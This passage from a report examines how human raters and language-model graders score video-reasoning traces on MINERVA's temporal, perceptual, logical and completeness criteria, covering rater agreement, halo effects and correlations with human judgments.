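People also agree well on which person or object a question refers to. Sugandhika and colleagues asked four students with a background in computer vision to answer 250 of the benchmark's questions by choosing a frame and drawing a box around the person, object or hand in question. They compared these boxes with the benchmark's own, most of which came from existing datasets. With a required overlap of only 0.25, the students' boxes were correct for 92% of the questions about a person and all of the questions about an object. The figures were lower for hands, at 83.6% for the left and 85.7% for the right.

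A stricter overlap threshold lowers some of these figures considerably. On questions that required both a person and an object, 88% of the object boxes were correct at an overlap of 0.25, but only 76% were at 0.5. Most of that drop reflects disagreement about where the object ends, not which object it is. This is encouraging for the perceptual criterion, because a rater usually needs to know only whether the model identified the right thing.

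The same two annotators who re-marked the times also agreed in every case on whether a question fitted its video and the action it was about. This is weak evidence that they judged fit reliably. The annotators had written the questions to fit, so nearly all of them should have, and two people who always answered yes would also agree every time.

Other kinds of perception leave more room for error. When people answered MINERVA's multiple-choice questions, they did well on all 13 skills but worst on counting. People can miscount because they weren't paying attention or because they have a different idea of what to count, and more care would fix only the first kind of disagreement between raters.

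There is less evidence about logic. Feng and colleagues had people review 2,500 candidate questions on four criteria, including whether the reasoning that led to the answer was sound. Gemini 3 Pro had already filtered the questions on the same criteria, but the reviewers still rejected the reasoning in 18.2% of them, the highest rate for any of the four criteria. They rejected 16.4% for lacking a correct answer that could be located in the video and 2.1% for having more than one possible answer. Only one person reviewed each question, so the figures do not show whether a second person would have rejected the same ones. The reasoning criterion also covered consistency with the video, which MINERVA scores under perception.

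One of MINERVA's examples shows how two careful people could disagree about logic. The question asks what colours the aliens speak in during a video. According to the reference trace, aliens appear at 06:04 and 08:29, with their words in green and red text. The model found no aliens because it took the video to be entirely about Scrabble. It rejected the first four options as irrelevant and chose the fifth, which it described as meaning that the question's premise was wrong. The fifth option was "Green and red", the correct answer.

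A rater could give this trace 2 for logic, because the fifth option is the right choice if there are no aliens and that option means the question is mistaken. Another rater could give it 0, because the model denied there were any aliens and then chose an answer about aliens. They would disagree about whether the model's misreading of an option counts as "information perceived", which raters must accept under the rubric when they score logic. The definition does not mention the question or the options. Nagrani and colleagues note that people and MiRA gave the trace low scores, but they do not break these down by criterion.

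### Completeness

To judge completeness, a rater has to know what counts as a step. The people who wrote MINERVA's reference traces had a definition, which included the rule that every step must be necessary to reach the answer, but the people who scored the models' traces had only the reference trace and the rubric's question about skipped steps.

Reference traces do not always follow the writers' rule. For the question about the moon's gravity, the reference trace includes two steps the calculation does not need: hearing the narrator connect weight with gravity at 02:20, and reading that weight is mass times the force of gravity. If a model left them out, one rater could give it full marks because the argument is complete, while another could give it a 1 because two reference steps are missing.

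*MIRAMIND* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of reasoning about mental health, tests its criteria more directly than MINERVA does. Two trained evaluators independently annotated 100 traces, and the researchers compared the evaluators with each other and with the automatic grader. One of the six measures, Step Adequacy, seems to penalise long traces as well as incomplete ones. Among the ten models and model variants compared, the one with the longest traces (10.0 steps on average) had the lowest Step Adequacy, at 0.19, while Llama 4, with 5.1 steps, had the highest, at 0.93. Traces with wrong answers automatically scored zero, but this can't explain the gap, because the model with the longest traces was slightly more accurate than Llama 4.

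These scores come from the automatic grader, but a person applying the criterion would face the same difficulty. MINERVA's raters only have to decide whether something is missing. For Step Adequacy, an evaluator also has to decide whether the trace includes too much, and two people can disagree about that even when they agree on everything in the trace. A mental-health professional might want a trace to rule out every alternative diagnosis, while a member of the public might find that trace tiring to read.

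### Causes of disagreement

Raters can disagree on the temporal criterion because the MINERVA rubric requires accurate time ranges but does not specify how close is close enough. In the connector example, the model was one second off, which most raters would accept. A five-second error is harder to judge. Results from Know-Show give an idea of how much this could matter. When the question was which action starts or ends first and at what time, 44.1% of GPT-4o's times were within two seconds of the correct one, 65.3% within four seconds and 75.7% within six. If one rater allowed two seconds and another allowed six, they would disagree on almost a third of these answers, even if both measured every time perfectly.

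How much a vague criterion affects agreement depends on the answers the raters are scoring. Students who answered the same kind of question were within two seconds 94.4% of the time and within six seconds every time, so the two raters would disagree on only 5.6% of the students' answers. A vague criterion can therefore look reliable in a trial with very good answers and then lead to more disagreement on ordinary ones.

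Some scores are the share of steps in a trace that have a given property, so they depend on how the rater divides the trace into steps. In MIRAMIND, the automatic grader splits each trace into units, then labels how each unit relates to the input and to earlier units. One of its results is an irrelevance rate. Suppose two people do the same by hand and both find the same irrelevant remark. If one divides the trace into five units and the other into ten, they will report rates of 20% and 10%, even though they have the same opinion of the trace.

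Raters can also disagree on MINERVA's completeness criterion because they differ on how much counts as one step. The model that counted 11 cars wrote only that it could see 11 cars passing by. A rater who treats the count as a single step will find nothing missing, while one who expects a separate observation for each car will find that the model skipped most of the steps. The reference trace also gives the count in one sentence, which supports the first rater, but the instructions don't specify which reading is correct.

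Two raters can notice the same faults but penalize them with different severity. On a three-point scale, a strict rater might give a 1 for any fault, while a lenient one might do so only for serious faults. MINERVA's raters also saw two models' outputs for each question, so a mediocre trace may have scored higher next to a bad one than next to a good one.

A single strict rater can greatly reduce a group's agreement. In the earlier example, where rater B always scored one point lower than rater A, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08. Adding a third rater who gives the same scores as A raises alpha only to 0.33. With four raters who give A's scores and one who gives B's, alpha is still only 0.53, even though all five rank the traces the same way.

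In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 631 German students' answers to tasks in critical online reasoning, which is the ability to find information online, judge its sources and argue from it. Two to five people had scored the answers on 103 criteria across eight tasks in economics and medicine. The researchers replaced one of these raters with a language model and recalculated alpha, a measure of agreement. With the best-performing combination of model and prompt, agreement stayed the same or rose for 91 of the criteria.

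On most criteria, then, the replaced rater had agreed with the other raters no better than the model did. Harsh scoring could explain this, but so could careless or inconsistent scoring. Baumartz and colleagues also tried 523 prompt configurations on 15 models, so their best result is probably partly luck. Alpha alone cannot show whether the whole group disagreed or only one rater did. To find out, researchers need to compare the raters' average scores and recalculate agreement with each rater left out in turn.

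Some disagreements come from differences in what raters know. MINERVA's question writers had to be familiar with the subject of each video, so anyone writing about a basketball game had to know the rules. The instructions for scoring traces don't require this. In the hockey example, a rater who knows the sport will recognise the deflected shot as an assist, which makes it the third pass. A rater who doesn't might accept a model's count of two passes and a shot, particularly since two was one of the answer options.

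In this case the reference trace explains the rule, so raters who already know it have less of an advantage. Expertise matters more when raters have to judge reasoning that the reference does not cover. For one part of their benchmark, Xiao and colleagues had two psychiatrists grade summaries of psychiatric research. The psychiatrists scored from 0 to 2, as in MINERVA, and a summary had to be accurate and complete to earn a 2. Before grading, they did a pilot round to agree on the boundaries between scores. This preparation addresses severity as well as expertise, and Nagrani and colleagues do not describe anything similar for the people who used their rubric.

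Even experts with the same standards and clear instructions will sometimes disagree, because some items have more than one defensible score. In RVG-Bench, the annotators came closest to the benchmark's answers on questions about what happens just before or after a named event, such as adding salt, with an average overlap of 0.856. The overlap was 0.588 for questions about a character's state of mind, such as which segment shows a girl's hesitation, and 0.566 for questions about what is abnormal in a video. With only 20 questions of each type, the exact values are uncertain, but the order makes sense because adding salt has a clear beginning, while hesitation may start with a glance, a pause or a step back.

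The annotators also agreed more with each other (average overlap 0.737) than with the benchmark (0.653). Gemini models proposed and refined the benchmark's intervals, and people then adjusted 12.7% of them. For some questions, the two annotators may have shared a reasonable reading that differed from the official one. A rater who treated the official interval as the only correct answer would have marked both down.

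Xiao and colleagues faced the same problem with questions about counselling, where several responses to a client may be appropriate. Their reference answers can therefore include more than one of 13 strategies. They score a model's choice by dividing the number of strategies it shares with the reference by the number that appear in either, which is also how the overlap between two time intervals is calculated. This allows for several good answers, but a model that chooses only one of two reference strategies scores 0.5, even if a counsellor would have been content with that one.

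## Do the criteria measure different things?

MINERVA gives each trace four scores, but the scores can overlap in what they measure. If completeness always rose and fell with the temporal score, for example, reporting both would add no information. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units". Rubric writers can aim for independence, but they need data to check whether they achieved it.

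### Two causes of high correlation

If traces with good temporal scores usually have good completeness scores too, one possible reason is that models that are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others. A model that can find the right moment in a long video is probably also better at working out which steps the question needs. In that case, the correlation comes from the models, and even a perfect rater would find it.

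The other possible reason is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. For example, a rater might give a fluent, well-organised trace full marks for perception without checking the details. Psychologists have documented this in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. In this case the correlation comes from the rater, and some of the scores are wrong.

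The reason scores correlate across criteria matters most when a trace is strong on one criterion and weak on another. If scores correlate because good models are good at everything, a trace with sound logic and bad timestamps will still get a high logical score and a low temporal score. A rater with a strong halo effect will give it middling scores on both.

The way human raters and MiRA score makes a halo effect likely. MINERVA's human raters score all four criteria together. MiRA writes its four scores one after another in a single response, so it has already given the perceptual score when it produces the temporal one. MiRA's prompt also includes the correct answer, so a wrong final answer could influence its scores on every criterion. Even without a halo effect, overlapping definitions can make scores on different criteria rise and fall together, since one error may count under two criteria.

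### MiRA's averages for eight models

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Nagrani and colleagues list MiRA's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for eight models. Their caption calls the fourth criterion "Correctness", but in the rubric it is completeness.

| Model | Perceptual | Temporal | Logical | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
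| InternVideo2.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The temporal and completeness averages have a Pearson correlation of about 0.92. Squaring this gives 0.85, so either average accounts for about 85% of the variance in the other. The perceptual and logical averages have a correlation of about 0.59, so either accounts for about 35% of the variance in the other. The other four correlations lie between 0.64 and 0.87.

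*Factor analysis* uses all the correlations at once. It models each criterion's score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus a remainder specific to that criterion. The weight of a factor in a criterion's score is that criterion's *loading* on the factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two criteria should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If one factor reproduces all the correlations well, the criteria are mostly measuring one thing.

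Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. For these eight models, this sum captures about 82% of the variance in the four averages once they are on a common scale. If the four criteria were uncorrelated, it would capture 25%.

Eight averages are too few to establish that the criteria measure one general quality, although the correlations look like strong evidence that they do. The usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.92 runs from 0.62 to 0.99, and the one for 0.59 runs from −0.20 to 0.91. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The intervals also assume that the eight models are unrelated, but two are versions of Gemini.

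The high correlation between the temporal and completeness criteria also depends heavily on VideoLLaMA3 and InternVideo2.5, which have far lower averages on both than the other models. Without these two models, that correlation falls from 0.92 to 0.53, and the correlation between perception and logic falls from 0.59 to 0.24. Their temporal and completeness averages may be low because they often wrote very short traces, like the magician example in MiRA's prompt, which gets 0 on both of those criteria.

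Even in this small table, the models' ranking depends on the criterion. InternVideo2.5 has a slightly higher perceptual average than Qwen2.5-VL but only half of Qwen2.5-VL's completeness average, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

### What averages hide

Correlations between model averages can differ greatly from correlations between traces. Suppose model A writes four traces that score (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the temporal and completeness criteria, and model B writes four that score (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The correlation between the two criteria is 0 within each model and 0.5 across all eight traces. The averages are (0.5, 0.5) for A and (1.5, 1.5) for B, so B scores one point higher on both criteria. If every model followed this pattern, the averages would correlate perfectly, although a trace's temporal score would not help predict how complete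 it was compared with the same model's other traces.

MINERVA has 1,515 questions, so the table summarises scores for about 12,000 traces. With the individual scores, researchers could calculate the correlations within each model, which would remove the effect of differences between good and bad models. They could also calculate them separately for right and wrong answers. If the correlations then dropped sharply, whether the final answer was right would probably explain much of the correlation between the criteria.

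Human scores for the same traces would also help. If MiRA's scores on different criteria correlate much more strongly than people's scores do, general ability can't be the whole explanation, because the traces are the same. Hu, Gao and colleagues made this comparison in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), using summaries that people and GPT-3.5 had scored on four criteria, including fluency and relevance. Most of the correlations between criteria were significantly higher for GPT-3.5.

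Noise could explain part of that gap, because random errors lower correlations and Hu and colleagues reduced such errors by sampling GPT-3.5 several times per summary. But they also read some of GPT-3.5's written explanations and found comments about other qualities in its assessments of fluency, which is more direct evidence that the model was mixing the criteria.

### Criteria that collapse into one

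The closest parallel to MINERVA's logical and completeness criteria comes from text questions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how typos and other small changes to a question affect a model's answers. GPT-5 graded the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for multiple-choice questions, scoring logical coherence, step completeness, clarity, answer justification and overall quality from 0 to 100 in a single prompt. All the scores correlated with each other at 0.9 or more, so the researchers kept only overall quality, which correlated at 0.94 or more with each of the others.

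That was a reasonable way to find out whether typos make reasoning worse and whether better reasoning goes with correct answers, but it doesn't show that coherence and completeness are the same quality. The two definitions overlap, because a missing step makes a trace less complete and may also mean that the next step doesn't follow from the one before. The scores were also generally high, averaging about 89 for questions without typos. If most traces are good in every respect, a minority that are bad in every respect can produce much of the correlation. Without separate human scores for each criterion, there is no way to tell how much of the correlation comes from a halo effect.

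In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap among more varied criteria. Four language models graded answers to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries, by comparing each one with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, but most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

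The factor analysis also suggested that the criteria overlap. Many had high *cross-loadings*, which means they loaded on other criteria's factors as well as their own. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the scores have poor *discriminant validity*, the property that measures of different qualities give different results.

Their conclusion about the scores is convincing, but a halo effect is only one possible cause. The answers came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and across such a wide range the better models will be better at nearly everything. The rubric also links correctness and conciseness directly, because its definitions of both include the advice that short answers typically score higher.

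Another of their results is hard to explain by halo alone. If one overall impression drove all the scores, scores on the five criteria should predict a grader's overall verdict well. They accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but at most 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it graded without reasoning first. Most of the variation in DeepSeek's verdicts must have come from noise or something other than the five criteria.

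### How to estimate halo

Measuring halo requires removing the correlation that comes from real differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026) did this for automatic essay graders in a preregistered audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies.

The audit uses a Rasch model, which predicts each score from the quality of the essay and the severity of the grader:

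log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the grader gives score level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the level below. θ is the essay's quality, α the grader's severity and δ the difficulty of the competency. ρ accounts for differences between the three rounds of scoring, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching level k. Together, these give an expected score for every essay, grader and competency.

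The *residual* is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the expected spread of that difference. For each grader, Sunkavalli correlated the residuals for every pair of competencies. The average of the ten correlations is the *residual halo*.

Applied to MINERVA, the model might predict that a rater will give a trace scores of 1.2, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.4. If the rater gives 2 on every criterion, all four scores are higher than predicted. This means little for one trace, but if the rater's four scores are often all above or all below the predictions, the residuals will correlate, and the rater's overall impression of each trace is probably affecting every score.

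Before any adjustment, the average correlation between a grader's scores on different competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After adjustment for the essays' estimated quality, the mean remaining correlation, or residual halo, was 0.264, so estimated quality accounted for much of the original correlation. Residual halo ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

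It is still unclear whether the graders show more halo than people do. Sunkavalli first compared them with trained human raters who had scored two sets of English essays. The human values were 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The graders' mean was higher than the pooled human value by slightly more than the registered margin of 0.10, but the graders had scored different essays, in another language and with another rubric.

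In a follow-up, the automatic graders scored the same English essays as the human raters, and Sunkavalli estimated the halo effect for both groups with one model per set. The result was the opposite of the earlier one.

| Essays | Automatic graders | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First English set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

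Sunkavalli considers the follow-up the better estimate but leaves the question open, partly because it was not in the registered plan.

The human raters' values rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when eleven automatic graders were added to the data, although the humans' scores had not changed. This is probably because the two people's shared opinion largely determines the model's estimate of an essay's quality when they are the only raters, but the graders' opinion dominates once they are included. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than the graders do will then have positive residuals on every criterion, which the method counts as halo even if the person is right.

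The model also gives each essay a single quality, θ. If grammar is in fact more closely related to vocabulary than to argument, the residuals for grammar and vocabulary will correlate even without any halo. Residual halo is therefore useful for comparing raters within one analysis, but a value from one study can't serve as a standard for another. Estimating it for MINERVA would also require several raters per trace, because with only one, the model can't separate the quality of a trace from that rater's impression of it.

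### Adding one error at a time

A more direct test is to add a known error to a text and see which scores change. Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality, and applied them all to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. For example, deleting a sentence from a summary should lower its score for informativeness but not for grammar. Spelling mistakes should lower the scores for grammar and for fluency, which includes grammar. Human annotators checked which scores each edit should affect.

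For each edit, the researchers measured the average drop in score on each criterion. A grader that keeps the criteria apart should give clearly lower scores on the criteria the edit was meant to affect and unchanged scores on the rest. Hu and colleagues found confusion between criteria in every model they tested, including GPT-4. Those models are now old, but the method works for any grader.

This test would be easy to apply to MINERVA's temporal criterion, since changing 05:12 to 07:15 in an otherwise correct trace should lower only the temporal score. The other criteria are harder to isolate. Deleting a step to test completeness usually deletes its timestamp too. In the question about the moon's gravity, changing 1.62 to 1.26 would add a perceptual error, but if the trace still multiplies by 5 and gets 8.1, its arithmetic is also wrong. Correcting the product to 6.3 fixes the arithmetic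 but changes the final answer, which might affect the grader's overall impression.

A good test also needs to check that scores change when they should, because a grader that gives every trace the same scores would show no confusion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both stability and sensitivity in seven automatic graders that judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With a cut-off that kept verdicts stable, the graders kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

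The graders also responded differently to two kinds of exaggeration that earlier researchers had treated as one. They noticed more often when a claim was broadened to more cases ("all basins" instead of "this basin") than when it was made more certain ("substantially and consistently improves" instead of "may improve"). The gap was about 12 percentage points, and its direction was the same for all seven graders. So a single criterion can contain two qualities that need separate scores, and MINERVA's temporal criterion, which has two questions, is an obvious candidate for splitting.

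### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric?

If halo comes from scoring all the criteria together, one remedy is to send the grader a separate request for each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) describes software that does this to prevent what it calls "criterion conflation". The grader then has to read the same text several times, although reusing the stored part of the prompt reduces the extra processing.

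The best evidence that scoring each competency separately helps comes from Sunkavalli's audit, in which six of the cheaper graders rescored 125 essays with one request per competency. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six graders showed less halo than before. The experiment was small and was not in the registered plan, but the effect is large.

Lower halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. Language models vary at random from one response to the next, so when a single request covers all five scores, a harsh response lowers them all together. Using a separate request for each score makes this variation separate too, which lowers the correlations between scores even if none of them gets closer to what a careful person would give.

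Feuer and colleagues also scored correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the collapse. This goes too far, because the ranking can stay the same while the correlations between criteria across individual answers change, as the example of models A and B suggests. Recalculating those correlations from the separate scores would be a better test.

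Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the two methods on a larger scale. Three language models scored 5,003 text-criterion pairs, once with separate requests and once with the whole rubric. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether cheaper classifiers could replace such graders, and their conclusion was the same with both methods. On criteria with ordered levels, the graders agreed more with each other than with the human scores whichever method was used, so separate requests did not remove their shared errors. Because the study did not measure halo, it doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result.

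Grading each criterion in a separate request also can't fix overlapping definitions, and it could make the problem worse. A grader that sees the whole rubric can treat a miscount as a perceptual error and leave the logical score alone. With separate requests, it may deduct marks for the same miscount under both criteria.

Researchers could test this on MiRA with only 800 requests, one per criterion for each of the 200 traces that people scored for the October 2025 version. If halo is the main problem, the correlations between MiRA's criteria should fall, and its correlation with the human scores on each criterion should rise. If separate requests only add noise, both sets of correlations should fall.

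## How closely do automatic graders follow human raters on each criterion?

With a reference trace in its prompt, MiRA's scores follow human ratings closely on MINERVA's temporal criterion (correlation about 0.8) and fairly closely on the perceptual one (about 0.6) in both versions of the paper. The versions differ widely on logic and completeness, where the correlations are 0.17 and 0.24 in the May 2025 preprint but 0.41 and 0.58 in the October 2025 conference version.

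### How MiRA scores a trace

MiRA consists of a fixed prompt and a language model that reads only text. For each trace, a program fills in the prompt, which has five parts:

1. a statement that the grader is an expert at grading students' answers to questions about videos
2. the four rubric questions and the scale from 0 to 2
3. four scored examples, each with a question, a reference trace, a "student's" trace and the four scores it should get
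4. the rubric questions again, with a note that perception covers objects, on-screen text, events and actions
5. the new question and its options, the reference trace, the correct answer and the trace to grade

The grader returns four whole-number scores in JSON, and Nagrani and colleagues halve them to fit a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt ends with a request for "JSON output and justification". If the grader follows that order, it writes any explanation after the scores, so the explanation can't affect them.

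In the example of the 11 passing cars, MiRA can find the temporal error by comparing the model's timestamp for the man's speech (07:15) with the one in the reference trace (00:05). The model's car count matches the reference, which supports a good perceptual score. But MiRA can't check a detail that the reference leaves out, such as the colour of a car, whereas a human rater could check the video.

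In the preprint, Nagrani and colleagues also ran MiRA without a reference trace. The prompt apparently left out the scored examples too, and they don't mention giving the grader the video. If so, the grader had little to judge from except the rubric, the question and the model's own account of the video.

### Two human studies

Both versions of the paper use the same rubric, rater instructions and main MiRA prompt, but they differ in their traces and range of graders.

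| | Preprint, May 2025 | Conference version, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 100 |
| Traces | 400 | 200 |
| Models that wrote the traces | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, VideoLLaMA3, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL |
| Graders | One, with and without a reference | Five, one of which also had the video |
| Human averages | One per criterion | One per criterion for each model |
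| MiRA's averages for the same traces | Yes | No |

The next table gives Pearson's r between each grader's scores and the human ones.

| Version | Grader | Temporal | Perceptual | Logical | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Gemini 2.0 Pro, no reference | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Preprint | Gemini 2.0 Pro, with reference | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Conference | Gemma-4B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
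| Conference | Gemma-27B | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Conference | Gemini 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Conference | GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Conference | Gemini 2.0 with video | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

The changes in logic and completeness are probably too large to be due to chance. For logic, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.26 for the preprint's 0.17 and 0.29 to 0.52 for the conference version's 0.41. For completeness, the intervals are 0.15 to 0.33 and 0.48 to 0.67. All four may be somewhat too narrow because each question contributed two traces. The change in logic is less certain because its intervals nearly touch, while those for completeness are well apart.

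The grader probably did not change. The preprint calls it Gemini 2.0 Pro and the conference version calls it only Gemini 2.0, but MiRA's averages for eight models on the full dataset are identical in the two papers. The difference therefore likely comes from the new traces and the new human scores.

The two versions also draw different conclusions. In the preprint, Nagrani and colleagues put the full-dataset scores for time and perception in the main text, because the grader reliably reflected human judgment on those criteria, and moved the other two criteria to the appendix. In the conference version, they call the correlations reasonable for all four criteria and especially high for time, perception and completeness. Someone who reads only one version could easily be misled about whether MiRA can grade completeness.

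### What the reference adds

In the preprint, adding the reference raised the correlation on every criterion except logic. The average scores show more of what happened.

| Scores from | Temporal | Perceptual | Logical | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.440 | 0.625 | 0.770 | 0.725 |
| MiRA without reference | 0.711 | 0.684 | 0.920 | 0.871 |
| MiRA with reference | 0.434 | 0.484 | 0.848 | 0.748 |

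Without a reference, the grader gave temporal scores that were far too high. It could check whether a trace gave times but not whether they were right, so a trace that placed the man's speech at 07:15 would look as good as one that placed it at 00:05. With the reference, its average temporal score was almost the same as the human raters'.

Even without a reference, the correlation was 0.56. The temporal criterion covers both whether the reasoning gives times and whether those times are right, so a grader can partly match human raters by checking only whether times are present. A short program that looks for timestamps might do about as well, and it would be a useful baseline for any claim that a language model can grade this criterion.

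For perception, giving MiRA the reference raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.45 to 0.59, but moved its average score from 0.06 above the human average to 0.14 below it. MiRA may have withheld credit for correct details that weren't in the reference. Human raters had the same reference, but they could also check the video or give the model the benefit of the doubt.

Completeness shows the opposite pattern. With the reference, MiRA's average score was only 0.02 above the human average, but its correlation with the human scores was just 0.24. MiRA took off about as many marks overall as the human raters did, but often from different traces. Without the reference, the correlation was only 0.07 and could easily be zero. This is unsurprising, because a grader can't identify missing steps without a reference showing which steps the question needed.

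With the reference, MiRA also ranked the criteria in the same order as human raters. Both gave the lowest average score to time, followed by perception, completeness and logic. Without the reference, MiRA scored perception lower than time.

However, these gains may not all come from the reference trace. If the prompt without a reference also had no scored examples, adding the examples could account for some of the improvement, particularly for time, since two of the four show a trace with no times getting 0. Running MiRA on the same 400 traces with only the examples, and then with only the reference trace, would separate the two effects.

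### Logic and the reference

Nagrani and colleagues find it reasonable that a reference doesn't help in grading logic. They say the criterion concerns only a trace's internal coherence, so the score depends on how well the grader can follow an argument that may look nothing like the reference.

The correlations fit this account. Logic went from 0.21 without a reference to 0.17 with one, a difference well within chance.

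The averages fit less well with the idea that logic is internal to the trace. If it is, adding a reference should not change the logical scores, but MiRA's average fell from 0.920 to 0.848, about halfway to the human average of 0.770. Something in the longer prompt made the grader stricter, possibly the examples rather than the reference trace, since one example gives 0 for logic to a model that miscounted the hearts on a building.

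The account also suggests that a capable grader should grade logic well without a reference, but MiRA did not. Its average of 0.920 is 1.84 on the original scale from 0 to 2, so it took off 64 points across the 400 traces and marked down at most 64 of them. Human raters took off 184 points, and since a trace can lose at most 2, they marked down at least 92. MiRA therefore gave full marks for logic to at least 28 traces in which people found a fault. The account explains why a reference wouldn't help, but it doesn't explain why MiRA missed so many faults without one.

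The scored examples may have counteracted the reference. The hockey trace gets 2 for logic although its total contradicts its steps, and a grader that learns from this will overlook the kind of internal contradiction that the criterion is meant to catch. The examples can't be the full explanation, though, because the same ones were in the prompt when the correlation reached 0.41 in the conference version.

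A more direct test would give the grader a reference trace from a different question. Its temporal and perceptual scores should then become useless, but its logical scores should barely change if Nagrani and colleagues are right about logic.

### Larger graders and graders with video

In the conference version, Nagrani and colleagues conclude that larger graders' scores generally correlate better with human scores. The trend is clearest for the perceptual criterion, where each larger model does at least slightly better. For the temporal criterion, most of the gain comes between Gemma-4B and Gemma-27B, two Google models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. For completeness, the correlation stops improving at 27 billion parameters.

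On logic, Gemma-27B correlates less with human raters than Gemma-4B does (0.23 against 0.32), while Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 correlate more than both. With 200 traces, the difference between the two Gemma models could be chance. The higher values for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1 give some support to the idea that grading logic depends on the grader's own ability. But their sizes are not public, so the improvement could just as well come from better training as from larger size.

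GPT-4.1's scores correlated slightly better with human ratings than Gemini 2.0's on three criteria and 0.01 worse on completeness. The researchers still chose Gemini 2.0 for MiRA because all four of its correlations were above 0.3. The differences are small enough that the choice probably matters little for these traces.

Giving Gemini 2.0 the video as well lowered all four correlations by 0.03 to 0.08. The grader received one frame per second, which adds about 720 images to the prompt for a video of average length. Nagrani and colleagues attribute the drop to "context dilution", meaning that the useful text becomes a small part of a very long prompt. They see this as an advantage of reference traces, which contain the relevant information in a much shorter form.

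That may be right, but the human scores are not a neutral standard for this comparison, because raters had the reference trace and did not need to watch each video. If a model correctly reports something that the reference leaves out, a grader with the video could give it credit while a rater who relied on the text did not. The correlation would then fall even though the grader was right. To settle this, someone would have to watch the videos for the traces on which the two graders differ.

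### A second grader in Minerva-Ego

In *Minerva-Ego*, the 2026 benchmark of kitchen videos, Nagrani and colleagues used MiRA with a newer grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a different prompt that has two scored examples instead of four. One example reuses the hockey question with a reworded trace, which still describes two passes, gives the count as three and gets 2 for logic.

The other example is new and separates the criteria better than the old ones did. The question is how many times heavier a second cube is than the first. The first weighs 44 grams and the second 116, so the answer is 2.64. The "student" loses a point for perception by misreading the second weight as 24 grams, and a point for logic by dividing the first weight by the second instead of the other way round. Time and completeness still get full marks, even though the answer is wrong.

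All four models graded this way did well on logic and completeness, and perception was the weakest criterion. Human raters in both MINERVA studies had instead given the lowest scores on the temporal criterion. The researchers suggest that perception scored low because the traces left out at least half of the relevant objects. The count of omitted objects gives the low perception scores some independent support.

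Nagrani and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro in experiments with hints about where and when to look in a video. They note that using the same model for hinting and grading could bias the results, so they repeated the grading with GPT-5, and the order of the models stayed the same. This is evidence against one kind of bias. If the Gemini models scored highest only because a Gemini grader favoured them, GPT-5 should have ranked them lower.

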